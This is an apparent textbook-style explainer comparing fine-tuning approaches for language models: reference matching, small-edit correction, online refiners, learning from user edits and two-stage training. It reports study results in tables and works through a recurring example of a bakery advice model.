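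Kaplan and colleagues traced much of the damage to similarity between new and old subjects. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. With a million places whose names resembled those of real cities, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers as names, it fell by at most four. Their simplified account of one training step is

change for an old place = step size × pull towards the new answer × overlap between the two places

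Overlap here means how similarly the model represents two places internally. Learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. A new town's rent tax would probably overlap with what the model has learned about other towns' taxes.

The effect was smaller with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by only 2.6 points, though this left it 7.4 points below the best level any run reached. With self-distillation, accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

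If the aim is to teach the model how to respond rather than new facts, the developer can remove unfamiliar claims from the references. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each reference into separate claims. Before training the model, they asked it five questions about each claim and collected two answers to each question. They kept a claim if at least two questions drew a correct answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. A second model then rewrote the reference without the rejected claims.

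They tested Qwen3-4B on descriptions of 500 varied subjects and biographies of 500 people.

| Training text | Claims with support, subjects | Claims with support, biographies | Refusals, subjects | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 76.6% | 36.0% | 2 | 4 |
| The model's own unchecked answers | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 | 6 |
| References without unfamiliar claims | 84.2% | 56.2% | 55 | 252 |

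The percentages exclude refusals. Removing unfamiliar claims made the remaining responses more accurate, but the model refused to write half the biographies and gave about half as many correct claims in total. Becker and colleagues found that the model mostly refused on subjects where ordinary fine-tuning led to false claims. The second row shows that using the model's own text for factual questions did not help without a check on its accuracy.

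The developer may do better to put the rent tax rate in the prompt. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, better suited than fine-tuning to adding new knowledge. They also consider continuing the model's initial training better than fine-tuning for this purpose.

### Correcting the model's own text

A developer can provide the missing words without asking the model to copy an entire reference. Yakovleva and colleagues do this with very small edits:

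1. The model writes its reasoning and answer.
2. An editor, which may be a program or another language model, finds the first place where the text breaks the instruction.
3. The editor replaces as little as possible. The replacement lasts only until the model's own next token differs from its original text, and averages fewer than two tokens.
4. The model continues from the corrected text. The editor checks again, for up to ten rounds, and the software discards text that still breaks the instruction.
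5. Training raises the probability of the replacement tokens alone. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for the text it wrote after each edit close to those of the starting model.

In the bakery case, the model might write "What an exciting plan! You have". The editor could replace "You" with "But", and the model might then mention the rent. If it returned to praise, the editor would correct it again.

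The researchers tested two versions, one that used a fixed set of edited texts and another that kept editing new output from the current model. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed instructions, then the accuracy on difficult mathematics problems that came without such instructions.

| Training | Instructions from training | Same instructions, new kind of prompt | New instructions | Mathematics |
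|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| All tokens of the edited texts | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| All tokens of GPT-5's responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, fixed texts | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, new texts throughout | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

Training on every token of the edited texts raised compliance to 40%, while training on just the edits in the same texts raised it to 87%. A two-token edit in a 1,000-token text gets 0.2% of the weight under ordinary reference matching, so the correction has little influence. Training on just the edits without the KL penalty still raised compliance to 85%, so the penalty doesn't explain the gap. On new instructions, though, removing the penalty lowered compliance from 68% to 30%.

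Training on complete responses from GPT-5 taught the model to follow the instructions well but lowered its mathematics accuracy by 18 points. Editing new texts throughout training worked best on the instructions used in training but transferred less well to new ones. The researchers suggest that later edits concentrated on the remaining failures in the six types of instruction used in training.

Those six types, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas, are much easier to check than flattery. Editing the bakery model's reply would be harder than scoring the finished reply, because the editor would have to recognise the omission, decide where the reply should have differed and supply a suitable word. The researchers used GPT-5 for edits that a program couldn't make.

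Training also taught the model to draft an answer, review it and revise it. Accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on single requirements of the kinds used in training, but fell from 93% to 91% on other kinds. The model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement. A bakery model could likewise learn to review its reply and still overlook the rent.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, combine the objectives differently. The model in training writes a response, and a frozen copy of the starting model revises it, under instructions to repeat correct text and fix mistakes. Training uses the revision as a reference response only if it scores higher than the original, in which case it adds a reference-matching loss to the usual reward objective.

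The starting model averaged 25.2% on four programming tests. Training with DAPO (the GRPO variant described earlier) raised this to 29.3%, and adding the refiner raised it to 33.0% but made training take 48% longer. Unlike with the small edits, the loss covers the whole revised response, although tokens the model already predicts well contribute little to it.

In separate experiments, reward training with the refiner kept improving after training with an ordinary KL penalty had levelled off. That comparison may favour the refiner, because the researchers deliberately chose a learning rate high enough to make training with the ordinary penalty unstable. The method also requires a starting model that can correct mistakes it is shown. If the frozen model in the bakery example is given the flattering reply and still misses the rent, its response is no better as a reference.

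### What a user's edit can teach

People who use writing assistants correct the output as part of their work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from these corrections. The edited text can serve as a reference response or as the preferred response in a pair with the original, or the size of the edit can be used to score the original, with a larger edit meaning a worse score.

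Suppose a bakery owner's accountant edits a model's reply, adding a sentence about the rent but leaving the praise. Reference matching teaches the model to write both the praise and the sentence about the rent, whereas a preference pair teaches it only that the edited reply is better than the original.

Let γ be the minimum probability that a user turns any draft into the ideal response. Under the researchers' assumptions, one round of edits leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance from the ideal distribution. A model that perfectly imitates the edits therefore has at most 20% of the distance left if γ is 0.8, but may have up to 80% left if γ is 0.2. Preference training doesn't have this limit, but it needs pairs that cover the relevant responses well. Learning from cost works best when the cost follows a simple pattern.

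In the experiments, a language model simulated users with hidden style preferences. "Strong" users corrected every departure from their preferences, while "weak" users corrected only some. The table shows how much editing strong users still did after training, on average and relative to the length of the response, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
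|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reference matching | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Reference matching helped much more with summaries when the training edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than reference matching when the edits were partial. Combining the two losses worked far better than either alone on summaries but not on emails. Models trained with DPO or both losses tended to repeat text, so the researchers trimmed the repetition before measuring. They didn't test learning from cost, and real users may edit less consistently than simulated ones.

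### Reference matching first, reward training second

Developers often train on reference responses first, so that the model produces good responses often enough for scoring to work. Suppose brief training on references raises the bakery model's success rate on the hidden rent error from 0.1% to 10%. The share of groups with both good and bad responses then rises from 0.8% to 57%. If the KL penalty measures distance from this new model, the best result at β = 0.5 rises from 0.7% to 45%.

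Training on reference responses first can also teach a format or fixed wording. The reward stage then rewards good replies that no reference contained and lowers the probability of the mistakes the model actually makes. Ma and colleagues note that this is why reward training for code usually begins with a strong model. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest starting with small edits, then rewarding correct answers once the model reliably follows the instructions.

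Pang and He describe training on reference responses first as the common remedy for a lack of rewards, but they add that this biases the result towards the first-stage model and often brings only small gains. For example, if the first stage almost eliminates list-style explanations, the model will rarely produce one for the reward stage to reinforce. Jin and colleagues found that too long a first stage can also erode other abilities. A developer can therefore sample groups of replies during that stage and switch to training on scores once most groups contain both good and bad replies.

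Scoring works from the start for the original bakery error, but the hidden one needs training on reference responses first. If a defect has features from both columns below, the two-stage order or training on edits may work better than either objective alone.

| Feature of the defect | Evidence favours reference matching when | Evidence favours a score when |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of good samples | Good replies are so rare that most groups contain none | Most groups contain both good and bad replies |
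| Quality of the scorer | No scorer exists, or it rates some bad replies above good ones | It agrees with people about the model's new replies |
| Number of acceptable responses | There is only one, or the references cover the variety well | There are many, and the references cover few of them |
| Importance of exact wording | Every word matters | Only the content matters |
| Knowledge required | The fact is new and can't go in the prompt (with protection for old facts) | The model knows the fact but leaves it out |
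| Cost of a sample | Each attempt takes hours | Each attempt takes seconds |
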